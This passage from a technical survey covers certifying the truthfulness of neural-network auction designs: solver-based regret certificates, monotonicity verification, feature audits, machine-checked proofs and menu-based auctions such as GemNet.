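Curry and colleagues' network for the 2 × 2 setting has two hidden layers of 128 units, so there are up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations of states, about 10⁷⁷. A solver avoids listing them by using *branch and bound*. It first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The linear program's maximum is at least as high as the true maximum, because the relaxed problem still allows every solution of the original. The solver then solves the relaxed problem with one δ fixed at 0, and again with it fixed at 1. If the maximum for one branch is lower than the utility of a bid the solver has already found, the best bid can't be in that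 branch, so the solver discards the branch and all its combinations. It finishes when the upper bound meets the utility of the best bid found, and the certified regret then equals the true regret at that profile. If the solver stops earlier, its current bound is still valid but may be higher than the true maximum.

The solver's speed depends heavily on l and u. Suppose a unit has l = −2 and u = 3, and its input is 0. Its true output is 0, but with δ = 0.4 the relaxed constraints allow up to 1.2. If the range were −0.5 to 0.5, they would allow at most 0.25. Wider ranges raise the bounds, so the solver discards fewer branches. Curry and colleagues therefore compute the ranges layer by layer, solving a relaxed version of the network each time.

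### Refitting RegretNet

Three parts of RegretNet do not fit into such a program. One is the softmax that turns scores into allocation probabilities, because no finite set of linear pieces can reproduce it. Curry and colleagues replace it with *sparsemax*, which returns the probabilities closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the outputs add up to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, it subtracts 0.3 and returns 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax would return about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

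To put sparsemax in the program, they add the conditions that identify the closest point. These conditions are linear, except that in certain pairs of numbers at least one must be zero, and solvers accept such pairs directly. They also replace the sigmoid, which keeps the payment fraction between 0 and 1, with a similar function made of straight pieces.

Sparsemax may make a gradient search harder. A bidder with a low enough score receives the item with probability exactly 0, and small changes to her bid don't change that, so the gradient is zero. With softmax, the gradient would be small but nonzero.

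The third obstacle is the payment, the fraction p̃ᵢ times the value of the allocation at the bidder's own bid. Because the fraction, the allocation and the bid all vary, the payment is a product of variables, which a linear program cannot contain. Curry and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They kept the rule and asked the solver to handle the products. An extra variable yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · bᵢⱼ splits the payment into two steps, the second being pᵢ = p̃ᵢ · yᵢ. The solver they used, Gurobi, can find the true maximum of such a program, but more slowly.
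- They let the network output the payment directly, which removes the products and with them the guarantee of individual rationality. Training then penalises any amount by which a payment exceeds the value of the allocation.

The direct version was unstable in training, so they first trained a network with the original architecture, then trained the simpler one to copy its outputs. The copy overcharged some honest bidders in 5.5% of profiles in the 1 × 2 setting and 4.6% in the 2 × 2 setting, but never by more than 0.0083.

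Their last change speeds up the solver. A unit whose range, from l to u, lies entirely above or below zero is always on or always off, so it needs no whole-number variable. Curry and colleagues encourage these *stable* units by adding the term −tanh(1 + u · l) to the training loss for each unit. The term is close to −1 when l and u have the same sign and are not tiny, and close to +1 when they are far from zero on opposite sides. In the 1 × 2 setting, this cut the average time per certificate from 25.6 seconds to 7.2.

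### Certified and empirical regret in 2020

The table shows average results for the first bidder, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. "Fraction" means RegretNet's payment rule, and "direct" means the version that doesn't guarantee individual rationality.

| Setting | Payment | Stability term | Seconds per certificate | Empirical regret | Certified regret | Empirical as share of certified |
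|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | Fraction | No | 25.6 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 73% |
| 1 × 2 | Fraction | Yes | 7.2 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 70% |
| 1 × 2 | Direct | Yes | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 84% |
| 2 × 2 | Fraction | No | 13.9 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 64% |
| 2 × 2 | Fraction | Yes | 5.8 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 63% |
| 2 × 2 | Direct | Yes | 5.5 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 53% |

The gradient search found between 53% and 84% of the regret that the solver certified, even with only two items. Curry and colleagues ran the search on 3,000 random profiles and the solver on 1,000 different ones, so the results can't be compared profile by profile. But based on the standard deviations they report, sampling error should move these percentages by only a few points, which is too little to explain the gap.

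These figures depend on the search as well as the networks. The search began at the truthful bid and took 1,000 steps, whereas RegretNet's standard test begins at 1,000 random bids. The best misreports were often far from the truthful bid, so starting there is a poor choice. With 300 random starts, ALGnet's test nearly matched the exhaustive search by You and colleagues in settings with two items. The 2020 result therefore shows that a single-start search can miss up to half the regret in a small auction, but it gives no correction factor for other searches.

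Most profiles had little regret, but a few in the 2 × 2 setting had about 0.1, roughly eight times the average. A bidder in that setting can earn at most 2.0. Certified regret also differed between bidders in the same auction. In the 2 × 2 network with direct payments, it averaged 0.011 for the first bidder and 0.017 for the second.

Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their certifiable networks did worse than the original RegretNet on both regret and revenue. They could not tell whether the new architecture or its tuning caused this. Their 1 × 2 networks earned between 0.568 and 0.593, more than the best truthful auction's 0.55, which is possible only because bidders could gain by misreporting.

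Solve times rose quickly with the number of items. For larger settings, Curry and colleagues used direct payments and 250 random profiles.

| Setting | Average seconds per certificate | Average certified regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 5.0 | 0.021 |
| 3 × 3 | 71.8 | 0.024 |
| 2 × 3 | 160.7 | 0.034 |

Adding an item gives the solver another number to optimise in the bid, but adding a bidder does not, because a certificate concerns one bidder and treats everyone else's bids as constants. Curry and colleagues could not firmly explain why certificates took longer with two bidders than with three, but suggested that the two-bidder network had learned a more complicated auction. At 161 seconds each, certificates for one bidder on 10,000 profiles would take almost 19 days on the desktop processor they used. Auctions with ten items, where the searches disagreed most, were far too large for the solver.

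### One certificate, one profile

Each certificate covers every bid that one bidder could submit, but only for one list of her true values and one list of rival bids. Her regret could be much larger for a combination of values and rival bids that the solver has not examined.

With additive values, a certificate does cover a little more than it seems to. Let U(v) be the highest utility a bidder with values v can get from any bid, with the rivals' bids fixed. If her values rise to v′, each bid still brings the same allocation and payment, and no item comes with a probability above 1. Her best utility therefore satisfies

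U(v′) ≤ U(v) + Σⱼ max(0, v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

The tester can then run the network once to get the truthful utility at v′ and subtract it to bound the regret there without calling the solver again. The bound is loose, because if both of her values in a 2 × 2 auction rise by 0.01, it allows for an extra 0.02, which is more than the average certified regret. No similar method works when the rivals' bids change, because small changes in those bids can change the network's output sharply.

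Certificates are more useful when combined with random sampling. The statistical bounds for a finite test set require the exact maximum gain at each profile, which the solver supplies. With 1,000 certified random profiles, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all profiles have regret above the largest certified value. With the 250 profiles in the larger settings, the limit is 1.2%.

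A single program could cover all profiles if the true values and the rivals' bids were variables too. The network would have to appear in it twice, once for the truthful bid and once for the misreport, which would double the number of whole-number variables. The utility would also contain products of values and allocation probabilities, though these can be avoided when there is only one item.

### All bids at once, for a single item

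Guo and colleagues use it in their October 2026 work on correlated bidders. They consider single-item auctions in which the network picks the winner deterministically. Such an allocation is *monotone* if a winner who raises her bid always still wins when the other bids stay the same. By Myerson's theorem, a monotone allocation becomes a truthful auction if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won and the losers pay nothing.

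Suppose a bidder wins whenever she bids above 0.62, given what her rivals bid. She then faces a fixed price of 0.62, and her own bid decides only whether she buys. Now suppose the network doesn't give her the item when she bids between 0.80 and 0.85. If she values the item at 0.82, she loses by bidding truthfully, but she can bid 0.70, win, pay 0.62 and gain 0.20. To prove that an auction is truthful, it is therefore enough to prove that its allocation has no such gaps.

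That question involves no utilities, payments or products. For each bidder i and each other possible recipient j, who may be the seller keeping the item, Guo and colleagues solve this program:

maximise b′ᵢ − bᵢ, over every list of bids and every higher bid b′ᵢ,

subject to i winning when she bids bᵢ and j winning when she bids b′ᵢ.

An auction with n bidders requires n² programs, or 25 for five bidders. If each program either has no solution or has a maximum of zero, the allocation is monotone for every possible list of bids, regardless of the distribution of values.

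The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 20 units each. The two copies together have 80 ReLU units, while a single copy of Curry and colleagues' 2 × 2 network has 256.

Training does not involve a search for misreports either. For each list of bids, the network learns to give the item to the bidder with the highest *marginal profit*, a version of Myerson's virtual value that allows for correlation and is never negative. For uniform values it is max(2x − 1, 0) at a bid of x. This rule would earn at least as much as any truthful auction, but with correlated bidders it is usually not monotone, and then a seller cannot collect that revenue. Guo and colleagues find that a small network, which cannot reproduce every detail of the rule, often smooths over small violations of monotonicity and learns a monotone rule.

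Two steps handle networks that fail the check. A failed check returns specific bids at which a winner would lose by bidding more, and further training penalises the network at those bids. If violations remain, a *repair* is possible when the auction runs. A second program holds the actual rival bids fixed and finds the highest bid at which the tentative winner would still lose, and the seller raises the winner's price to that level. The bidder always wins above that price, so she again faces a fixed price that her own bid cannot change. If she bid less than that price, the item stays unsold.

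The seller can also raise a price to earn more, because higher prices never make an allocation less monotone. With one bidder whose value is uniform, a seller who starts at any price up to 0.5 ends at 0.5, the price that earns the most revenue.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 value distributions. Forty were random, seven came from magic squares, twelve were built to be difficult, three came from real markets, and three had smooth formulas. They compared each auction's revenue with that of the marginal-profit rule, which is unattainable. The table shows the average shortfall for the random distributions and, with two bidders, for the magic squares.

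| Bidders | Verified network | RegretNet made truthful | Second-price auction with the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

For the middle column, Guo and colleagues trained a RegretNet with two hidden layers of 50 units each, discarded its payment network, checked the allocation for monotonicity and derived the payments from it. The allocation passed the check every time, but with five bidders the resulting auction earned slightly less than the second-price auction. Deriving the payments this way removes the revenue that RegretNet usually gains from incentive violations. The comparison is still uneven because their method needs the exact distribution of values, whereas RegretNet learns from samples. They also note that RegretNet may need much more training than the 20,000 steps that both methods received.

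On the real data from eBay auctions, sales of Ethereum block-building rights and an electricity market, the average shortfall was 2.0%, compared with 22% for the second-price auction. The eBay distribution is based on only 13 auctions in which the same two people bid.

For most distributions, training produced a monotone network without counterexamples or repair. With two bidders, the first network trained was usually monotone, and with three to five bidders at least six in ten were. Two of the distributions built to be difficult required the full procedure. On one of them, the best revenue from 100 training runs was 0.452 among networks that were monotone throughout and 0.463 among repaired networks.

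Verification time limits the size of the networks. Verification took between 21 and 100 minutes for the ten RegretNets with five bidders. Repair requires the seller to solve a few small optimization problems at each auction. This takes an instant for one auction, but estimating revenue over 10,000 auctions helped push some training runs to six hours.

Guo and colleagues also extended the check to several identical units when each bidder wants only one. The programs must then cover every set of winners that includes a bidder and every set that excludes her. For five bidders and two units, this takes 275 programs instead of 25. The average shortfall was 0.67%, compared with 5.1% for the standard uniform-price auction with the best reserve.

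### Why different items are harder

Monotonicity has a counterpart for several different items. Take the truthfulness conditions for two lists of values v and w, with the rivals' bids fixed, and add them. The payments cancel, leaving

(a(v) − a(w)) · (v − w) ≥ 0

With one item, this means that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. The condition is necessary but not sufficient when there are several items. For example, an auction with one bidder and two items might respond to four possible reports as follows.

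| Reported values | Chance of getting the first item | Chance of getting the second item |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Every pair of rows satisfies the inequality, but no payments make this auction truthful. A bidder with values (1, 0) would gain 0.5 in value by reporting (1, 1), so reporting (1, 1) must cost at least 0.5 more than reporting (1, 0). A bidder with values (1, 1) would gain 0.5 in value by reporting (0, 1), so (0, 1) must cost at least 0.5 more than (1, 1). A bidder with values (0, 1) gets equal value from reporting (0, 0), so (0, 0) cannot be cheaper than (0, 1). A bidder with values (0, 0) only wants to pay less, so (1, 0) cannot be cheaper than (0, 0). Together, these conditions require (1, 0) to cost at least 1 more than itself.

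A verifier for several items would therefore have to rule out such cycles of any length or bring the payments back into the program. No published verifier appears to do either for every profile of a multi-item network, or even for a whole region of profiles. The February 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* mentions certification of trained networks only in "restricted settings" and cites the 2020 work. Curry and colleagues called their own method relatively naive and expected the faster techniques already used to verify image classifiers to carry over.

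Jiang and colleagues computed a revenue ceiling of 0.892 for the 2 × 2 setting. Comparing an auction's revenue with this ceiling can show that the auction is untruthful, as it did with RegretFormer, but an auction that earns less than the ceiling may still have regret. Curry and colleagues' 2 × 2 networks earned between 0.874 and 0.882, and the solver found an average regret of more than 0.01 in each.

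### An audit of a network's internal features

Researchers can also examine the internal workings of a large trained auction without proving anything about it. Kong and colleagues, who write that formal verification "struggles to scale", did this in November 2026 for a CITransNet with two bidders and five items. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a longer list of mostly zeros. Each entry, or *feature*, is then more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing.

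For each bidder-item pair, the autoencoder turned 64 internal numbers into 512 features, with at most 32 active at once. Feeding its reconstruction back into the auction barely changed the outcomes. Allocation probabilities changed by a total of 0.003 on average, and payments by 0.0005.

Kong and colleagues then multiplied one feature at a time by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. For 165 features, this steadily moved an economic quantity, such as revenue or the share of her value that a bidder pays, in the direction they had predicted. They searched again for the best misreports at each setting, and the regret they found rose significantly with 26 of the features and fell significantly with 17. The two strongest effects came from features that let bidders keep more of their value. Doubling one raised average regret by 0.033, and doubling the other raised it by 0.030.

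These experiments can show a designer which internal quantities affect the incentive to misreport, but they don't put an upper bound on that incentive. When amplifying a feature lowers the regret found by search, the profitable misreports may have disappeared, or the search may no longer find them. A solver could tell which, but not on a network of this size and type. The attention layers in CITransNet multiply internal quantities together and use softmax functions, and Curry and colleagues had to remove these same obstacles from a much simpler network.

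### Machine-checked proofs

A solver's certificate is only as reliable as the solver, a large program that works with rounded numbers. Curry and colleagues checked that the utilities in their integer program matched those computed by the network to within about 0.000001. *Proof assistants* such as Lean, Isabelle and Coq give a stronger guarantee. A person or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small, heavily tested program checks every step.

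Economists and computer scientists have applied proof assistants to auctions for more than a decade. *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (Lange, Caminati and colleagues, 2013) used four systems to reproduce Vickrey's 1961 theorem on second-price auctions. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) covered auctions with bids on bundles and used Isabelle to produce a running program from the checked definition.

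A checked proof guarantees only what its theorem states. As *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) explains, the Isabelle work on bundles proved that the auction sells only the goods available, never charges a negative price and gives one definite result for any bids. These properties do not imply truthfulness. *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions* (2014) builds on a Coq proof of truthfulness, which shows that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a second-price or English auction. It proposes that a software agent arriving at an auction house would download the rules together with the proof and check the proof before bidding. The auctioneer would do the work of proving, and the agent would do only the much smaller work of checking.

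AI models now write most of the code in such projects. In 2026, two groups independently released Lean libraries called *EconCSLib*. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe over 1,300 checked theorems and lemmas, including results on the second-price auction, its generalisation to many items and Myerson's optimal auction. People write the main definitions, and AI models help with the proofs. Garg (2026) had an AI agent formalise research papers, 20 of them completely, and wrote no Lean himself. His library covers truthfulness for several kinds of auction. The computing for thirteen finished papers and about five unfinished ones cost roughly $16,000 at list prices.

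Garg finds that most errors arise when the AI agent translates a paper's claims into Lean. For example, the agent can mistakenly add an assumption to a theorem, so that Lean checks a weaker claim than the paper makes. A second AI process reviews the translations, but people have checked few of them.

Formal verification has gone further for ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Nobody appears to have published a comparable proof for a trained auction network. Neither Lean library lists one, although Garg mentions separate work that uses Lean to verify neural-network software.

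For a single-item network of the size that Guo and colleagues use, most of what a Lean proof of the bound would need already exists. When a solver discards a branch because its constraints contradict each other, it can supply multipliers that combine them into an obviously false inequality such as 0 ≥ 1. Lean could check that arithmetic exactly. The library that Bei and colleagues built already includes Farkas' lemma, which justifies this step, and Myerson's auction. The remaining work would be to translate the network and every branch of the solver's search into Lean.

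A multi-item RegretNet has some regret, so we can prove only that its regret never exceeds some ε, and the proof would still have to cover a vast number of combinations of on and off units. AI can reduce the human work of writing a proof, but it does not by itself reduce the number of cases. Retraining the network would change its weights and require a new proof, whereas one proof covers every trained network if the design is truthful for every setting of its weights.

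## Auctions that are truthful by construction

A menu is a list of allocations, each with a price, that the auction computes without using the bidder's own bid. If the auction then always gives her the option that is best according to her bid, she cannot gain by misreporting, whatever the network's weights are.

The proof takes one line. Suppose her rivals' bids produce options (αₖ, pₖ), where αₖ lists her probability of receiving each item and pₖ is the price. Write k(b) for the option with the highest b · αₖ − pₖ. If her true values are v, then for any other bid b

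v · α₍ₖ₍ᵥ₎₎ − p₍ₖ₍ᵥ₎₎ = maxₖ (v · αₖ − pₖ) ≥ v · α₍ₖ₍b₎₎ − p₍ₖ₍b₎₎

The left side is her utility from bidding truthfully, and the right side is her utility from bidding b. A misreport can only get her a different option from the same list, and bidding truthfully already gets her the best one. If her bid could change the list, a misreport might get her an option from a better list. If the auction sometimes missed the best option, the equality would fail. The argument does not cover bidders who coordinate their bids.

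Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that every truthful auction gives each bidder the best option on a menu set by her rivals' bids. The menu is the list of outcomes she could get by changing her own bid while the rivals' bids stay fixed, and truthfulness means that honest bidding gets her the best outcome on it. A designer who uses only menus therefore rules out no truthful auction. Designers usually add an option with no items at a price of zero, which guarantees individual rationality.

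### One bidder: RochetNet

RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues built alongside RegretNet, learns a menu of allocations and prices for a single bidder. The network's weights are the menu's few hundred or few thousand entries, and training adjusts them to raise revenue.

For one bidder and two items, with values uniform between 0 and 1, theorists know that the revenue-maximizing menu charges 2/3 for either item and about 0.862 for both. It earns about 0.549 on average. A bidder with values 0.9 and 0.5 would gain 0.233 from buying the first item, lose 0.167 on the second and gain 0.538 from the pair, so the auction sells her both.

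A small price change can make the bidder switch options, so revenue jumps and has no useful gradient. During training, RochetNet therefore replaces the choice with a softmax of the options' utilities, each multiplied by a sharpness c. A larger c gives the best option more weight. After training, the auction must go back to picking the single best option.

### Several bidders: affine maximisers

With several bidders, their purchases have to fit together, because no two of them can have the same lamp. An *affine maximiser auction* avoids conflicts by choosing one allocation for everybody from a list of candidates. The designer gives each bidder a positive weight wᵢ and each candidate k a *boost* βₖ, and the auction picks the candidate with the highest score:

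score(k) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (bᵢ · Aₖᵢ) + βₖ

Here Aₖᵢ is what bidder i receives under candidate k. Let score₋ᵢ(k) be the same sum without bidder i's own term, and k\* the winning candidate. She pays

pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) · [maxₖ score₋ᵢ(k) − score₋ᵢ(k\*)]

Suppose two bidders bid 0.80 and 0.45 for one item. The candidates are keeping the item, giving it to the first bidder and giving it to the second. With equal weights of 1 and a boost of 0.50 for keeping the item, the scores are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.45, so the first bidder wins. Without her term, the scores are 0.50, 0 and 0.45. She pays the highest of these minus the score of the winning candidate, which is 0.50 − 0 = 0.50. This is a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.50. If the designer doubles the second bidder's weight, the scores become 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. The second bidder then wins and pays 0.80 divided by her weight of 2, or 0.40, and she would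 pay the same after any winning bid.

Replacing k\* with any candidate k in the payment formula gives a price for k that doesn't depend on bidder i's bid. The candidates and their prices form her menu. Her utility from k is its score at her true values minus a number she can't affect, all divided by wᵢ. The candidate that wins when she bids truthfully is therefore the best one on her menu.

The formula ties every price to the scores, which prevents the seller from collecting some revenue. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two bidders whose values for one item always add up to 1. If the second bidder bids 0.1, the first must value the item at 0.9, and the seller would like to charge her 0.9. If the second bids 0.4, the seller would like to charge the first 0.6. But in an affine maximiser with a fixed list of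 deterministic allocations, the first bidder's price cannot fall as the second's bid rises. A seller who wants to sell to her in both cases can therefore charge at most 0.6 in either.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is an extra payment that depends only on the other bidders' bids. In a second-price auction, the first bidder would pay 0.1 when her rival bids 0.1, and the extra payment adds 0.8. She owes the 0.8 whatever she bids, so it gives her no reason to misreport. But if her value were 0.5, she would lose 0.4, so training penalises negative utility. To guarantee that no bidder makes a loss, Sun and colleagues let any bidder who would make one withdraw, receiving nothing and paying nothing. A bidder whose utility would have been u then gets the larger of u and 0. Any bid that maximises u also maximises this, so she still has no reason to misreport.

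The gain from extra payments is largest when rivals' values move in opposite directions. In a 2 × 5 setting with strong negative correlation, a standard learned affine maximiser earned 1.88. The version with extra payments earned 2.37, but bidders lost money in 3.9% of test samples. Letting them withdraw reduced revenue to 2.27.

A network can also propose new candidates for each auction, as long as it doesn't see the bids. *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) does this for social media feeds, where an advert's clicks depend on the posts around it. In its main test, each feed holds 18 posts and 6 of 10 adverts in any order, which allows about 10²⁶ feeds. A transformer proposes a few dozen or a few hundred of them using everything except the bids. The auction picks the proposal with the highest total value and charges each advertiser the loss her presence causes the others, calculated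 over the same proposals. During training, the transformer's reward is the value of the best feed it proposes, so it learns to propose feeds that suit different bids.

MIRT reached a total value of 32.1 with 32 proposals and 32.5 with 256. Two rival auctions trained with a regret penalty each reached 31.1, and their measured regret was as high as 10% of an advertiser's utility. Truthfulness therefore did not reduce total value relative to these rivals. With 256 proposals, MIRT collected 2.76 in payments, compared with 3.26 for one rival and 2.50 for the other.

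### GemNet: separate menus that must fit together

Affine maximisers cover only some truthful auctions. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) starts from Hammond's theorem and gives each bidder her own menu. One network produces the allocations and another the prices, and both take only the other bidders' bids as input. A menu usually has 300 options, or 1,000 when there are more than five items.

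When bidders choose from separate menus, two of them can choose the same item. Suppose Ann's best option is the lamp. Ben values the lamp at 0.2 and a chair at 0.6, and his menu offers the chair for 0.30 or both for 0.40. He would gain 0.30 from the chair alone and 0.40 from the pair, so he chooses the pair, which includes the lamp Ann chose.

The seller can solve this by raising the price of Ben's pair above 0.50, so that he prefers the chair, as long as the increase depends only on Ann's bid. Rationing the lamp after the bidders choose would not work. Ben's allocation would then depend on Ann's choice, which depends on her menu, which depends on Ben's bid, so he could bid to change what she chooses.

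GemNet first trains the networks to raise revenue with a penalty for promising more than one of any item. Conflicts remain at a small share of profiles, up to 0.1% or 0.5% depending on the setting. A second stage then removes them by changing prices:

1. Lay a grid over the possible values, for example 100 × 100 points per bidder with two items.
2. Fix a grid point for the rivals' bids. This fixes Ben's menu, apart from the price changes to be found.
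3. For each grid point that Ben's own values could take, work out what the rivals would choose and mark which of Ben's options conflict with it.
4. Solve a mixed-integer program for the smallest price changes that make Ben's best compatible option beat every other option by a margin sₘ, at all of his grid points at once.
5. Repeat for every grid point of the rivals' bids, and then for the next bidder, using the prices already changed.

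The program always has a solution, because high enough prices make everyone choose the empty option. When the auction runs, the networks produce a menu from the rivals' actual bids, and the auction adds the price changes from the nearest grid point. Neither step uses Ben's bid, so his menu is still independent of it.

The guarantee so far covers only the grid. Wang and colleagues extend it using the networks' *Lipschitz constants*, which cap how fast an output can change with the input. If no bid moves by more than x, no allocation probability moves by more than Lₐ · x and no price by more than Lₚ · x. With grid spacing ε, every bid is within ε/2 of a grid point. Between that point and the actual bids, an option's utility can change because the bidder's values differ, because the allocation differs or because the price differs. Adding up the three and doubling the total gives the margin

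sₘ = Lₐ · (m · v_max · ε + m · ε²/2) + ε · Lₚ + ε

where m is the number of items and v_max the highest possible value. The best option led by at least sₘ at the grid point. It can lose at most half of that, and a competitor can gain at most half, so it still leads. Everyone therefore chooses the same options as at the grid point. The allocations in those options may have shifted slightly, by at most Lₐ · ε/2 per bidder. A second margin leaves that much of every item unallocated at the grid points, so the total never exceeds 1.

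Spectral normalisation, which limits each layer's weights, kept Lₐ between 0.00001 and 0.0001 in most experiments. With values between 0 and 1, moving all the rivals' bids across their whole range would change an allocation probability by at most 0.0001. In effect, GemNet learns a fixed list of allocations and adjusts their prices to the rivals' bids.

The published margin appears too small for additive bidders with three or more items. Its last term, ε, allows for changes in the bidder's own values, but with additive values those changes add up across items. Suppose the grid spacing is 0.10 and the menu doesn't respond to rivals, so the margin is 0.10. Suppose also that, at a grid point, the empty option gives the bidder 0.10 more utility than a conflicting option with three items. If each of the bidder's values is actually 0.05 higher, the three items are worth 0.15 more and the bidder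 prefers the conflicting option. Replacing the last ε with m · ε/2 would fix this.

Two other steps also lack the margin as printed. The first speeds up the programs by keeping a bidder's original choice at most grid points, but its constraint requires only that this choice be no worse than the others. The second is a remark that with two bidders, changing only the first bidder's prices is enough, but the argument also requires the second bidder's choice to stay the same between grid points.

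These gaps can make the allocation infeasible, but each bidder still gets the best option on a menu she can't influence, so she can't gain by misreporting unless the seller starts rationing. Conflicts are much easier to find than regret, because a tester only has to run the auction and add up the allocations. If the tester finds no conflicts in 10,000 random profiles, she can be 95% confident that they affect at most 0.03% of profiles, and this estimate doesn't depend on how well she searches for misreports.

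In the 2 × 2 setting, changing the prices directly requires solving 10,000 programs at an average of 9,771 seconds each, or about three years of computing. Skipping grid points without conflicts, allowing only price increases, and using a coarser grid where the networks are smooth reduce this to 3,527 programs of about one second each, or roughly an hour in total. The grid still grows exponentially with the number of items. With a hundred points per item, a bidder with five items would need 10¹⁰ points. A coarse grid has fewer points but requires large margins that push prices up.

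### The revenue price of exact truthfulness

The table compares average revenue. Values are uniform between 0 and 1 in every row but the last, where three bidders compete for one item and each value is uniform between 0 and 3 with probability 3/4 and between 3 and 8 otherwise. AMenuNet is a learned affine maximiser. The "regret-trained" column shows the better result from RegretNet and RegretFormer, as Wang and colleagues reported it.

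| Setting | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | Regret-trained | Reported regret of the regret-trained auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2 × 5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.31 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3 × 5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |
| 3 × 1, irregular values | 2.368 | 2.337 | 2.346 | 2.531 | 0.0078 |

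In the 2 × 2 setting, GemNet earns 0.878, which is 0.030, or about 3%, less than the auction that earned 0.908. At least 0.016 of that difference comes from incentive violations, because 0.908 is above the ceiling of 0.892 for truthful auctions from Jiang and colleagues. GemNet is therefore at most 0.014 short of the best truthful auction. RegretNet, whose small regret held up under stronger searches, also earned 0.878 in the re-evaluation by You and colleagues.

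The last row is even clearer because, for one item, Myerson's auction earns the most revenue of any truthful auction. GemNet earns 0.9% less than Myerson's auction, and the regret-trained auction earns 7% more.

The regret-trained auctions' revenue in this comparison therefore depends on regret, and the reported figures probably understate that regret. You and colleagues found much hidden regret in RegretFormers that had similar revenue in the 2 × 2 and 2 × 5 settings. Wang and colleagues also warn below their table that the real regret might be higher.

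Excess revenue alone can't show that a regret figure is too low, because a small regret can allow a much larger increase in revenue. Under the one-bidder formula behind the score of Rahme and colleagues, a regret of r can add about 2√(R · r) to a revenue of R. For R = 0.9 and r = 0.0005, the increase is about 0.04, which is more than the whole excess in the 2 × 2 setting.

In the 3 × 5 row, the regret-trained auction earned slightly less than separate Myerson auctions, so it was a weak baseline for GemNet. GemNet's 3.124 is also surprisingly high. A seller with ten items could run that auction twice, on five items each, and earn 6.25 truthfully in the 3 × 10 setting. That is more than RegretFormer's 6.18, which came with a regret of about 0.37. GemNet may be that far ahead, but someone should recompute the figure. The paper's text and table also disagree in other settings. For 2 × 2, the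 text gives 0.8979, which no truthful auction can earn, so the table's 0.878 must be correct.

The strongest evidence for GemNet comes from a setting where the optimal revenue is known, with two items whose values can each take only two levels. GemNet matched the optimal revenue to four decimal places in six of seven versions and missed by 0.001 in the seventh. The price changes raised revenue in these tests, for example from 7.4735 to the optimal 7.4774 with two bidders and values of 3 or 4.

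### Bundles and school places

If a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, a menu option can list one probability per item. Otherwise, those probabilities don't determine what the option is worth to the bidder. For example, a probability of one half for each of two shoes could mean getting the pair half of the time or a single shoe every time. The option must instead give a probability for each bundle, and 50 items have 2⁵⁰ bundles.

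*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) represents each option on a single bidder's menu by a few weighted points, eight by default. A trained differential equation moves each point towards a corner of a cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1, and rounding turns the result into a bundle. Training adjusts the points, weights and prices. On a standard set of simulated auctions with 50 to 150 items, revenue was 1.11 to 2.23 times that of simpler menus. Much of this gain comes from lotteries between bundles. In one setting with 50 items, revenue was 279 when each option had a single bundle and 590 when each had two.

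Extending this to several bidders would require adjusting prices on a grid of bundle values, as GemNet does. With ten items, each bidder has 1,023 bundle values, so even two grid points per value would give 2¹⁰²³ combinations.

Menus also work without money. *MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026), which shares its name with an earlier single-buyer auction, uses a network to assign students to schools. For each student, the network takes everyone else's preferences and the schools' priorities and capacities as input, and outputs the probability that each school is open to her. She gets the first open school on her reported ranking. Suppose school A is worth 1 to her, school B is worth 0.6, and each is open half the time. Ranking A first gives her 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.65, and ranking B first gives her 0.55. In general, swapping two neighbouring schools into their true order never hurts her, and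 a sequence of such swaps can turn any false ranking into the true one, so she can't gain by misreporting.

Like GemNet's first stage, MenuNet only discourages overfilling schools through a penalty, and it has no second stage to guarantee that schools stay within capacity. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 students and ten schools, expected overflow stayed close to the permitted limit but exceeded it slightly in a few cases. Students had less reason to envy others than when students chose in random order, and fewer useful places went unfilled than under deferred acceptance, the method many school systems use. Average student welfare was slightly lower than under either method.

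### What still needs testing

A menu makes testing much easier because the tester doesn't have to search over bids. At a given profile, a bidder's regret is at most the utility of the best option on her menu, according to her true values, minus her utility from the option she received. Computing this upper bound takes one pass over the menu, and a gradient search does not provide one.

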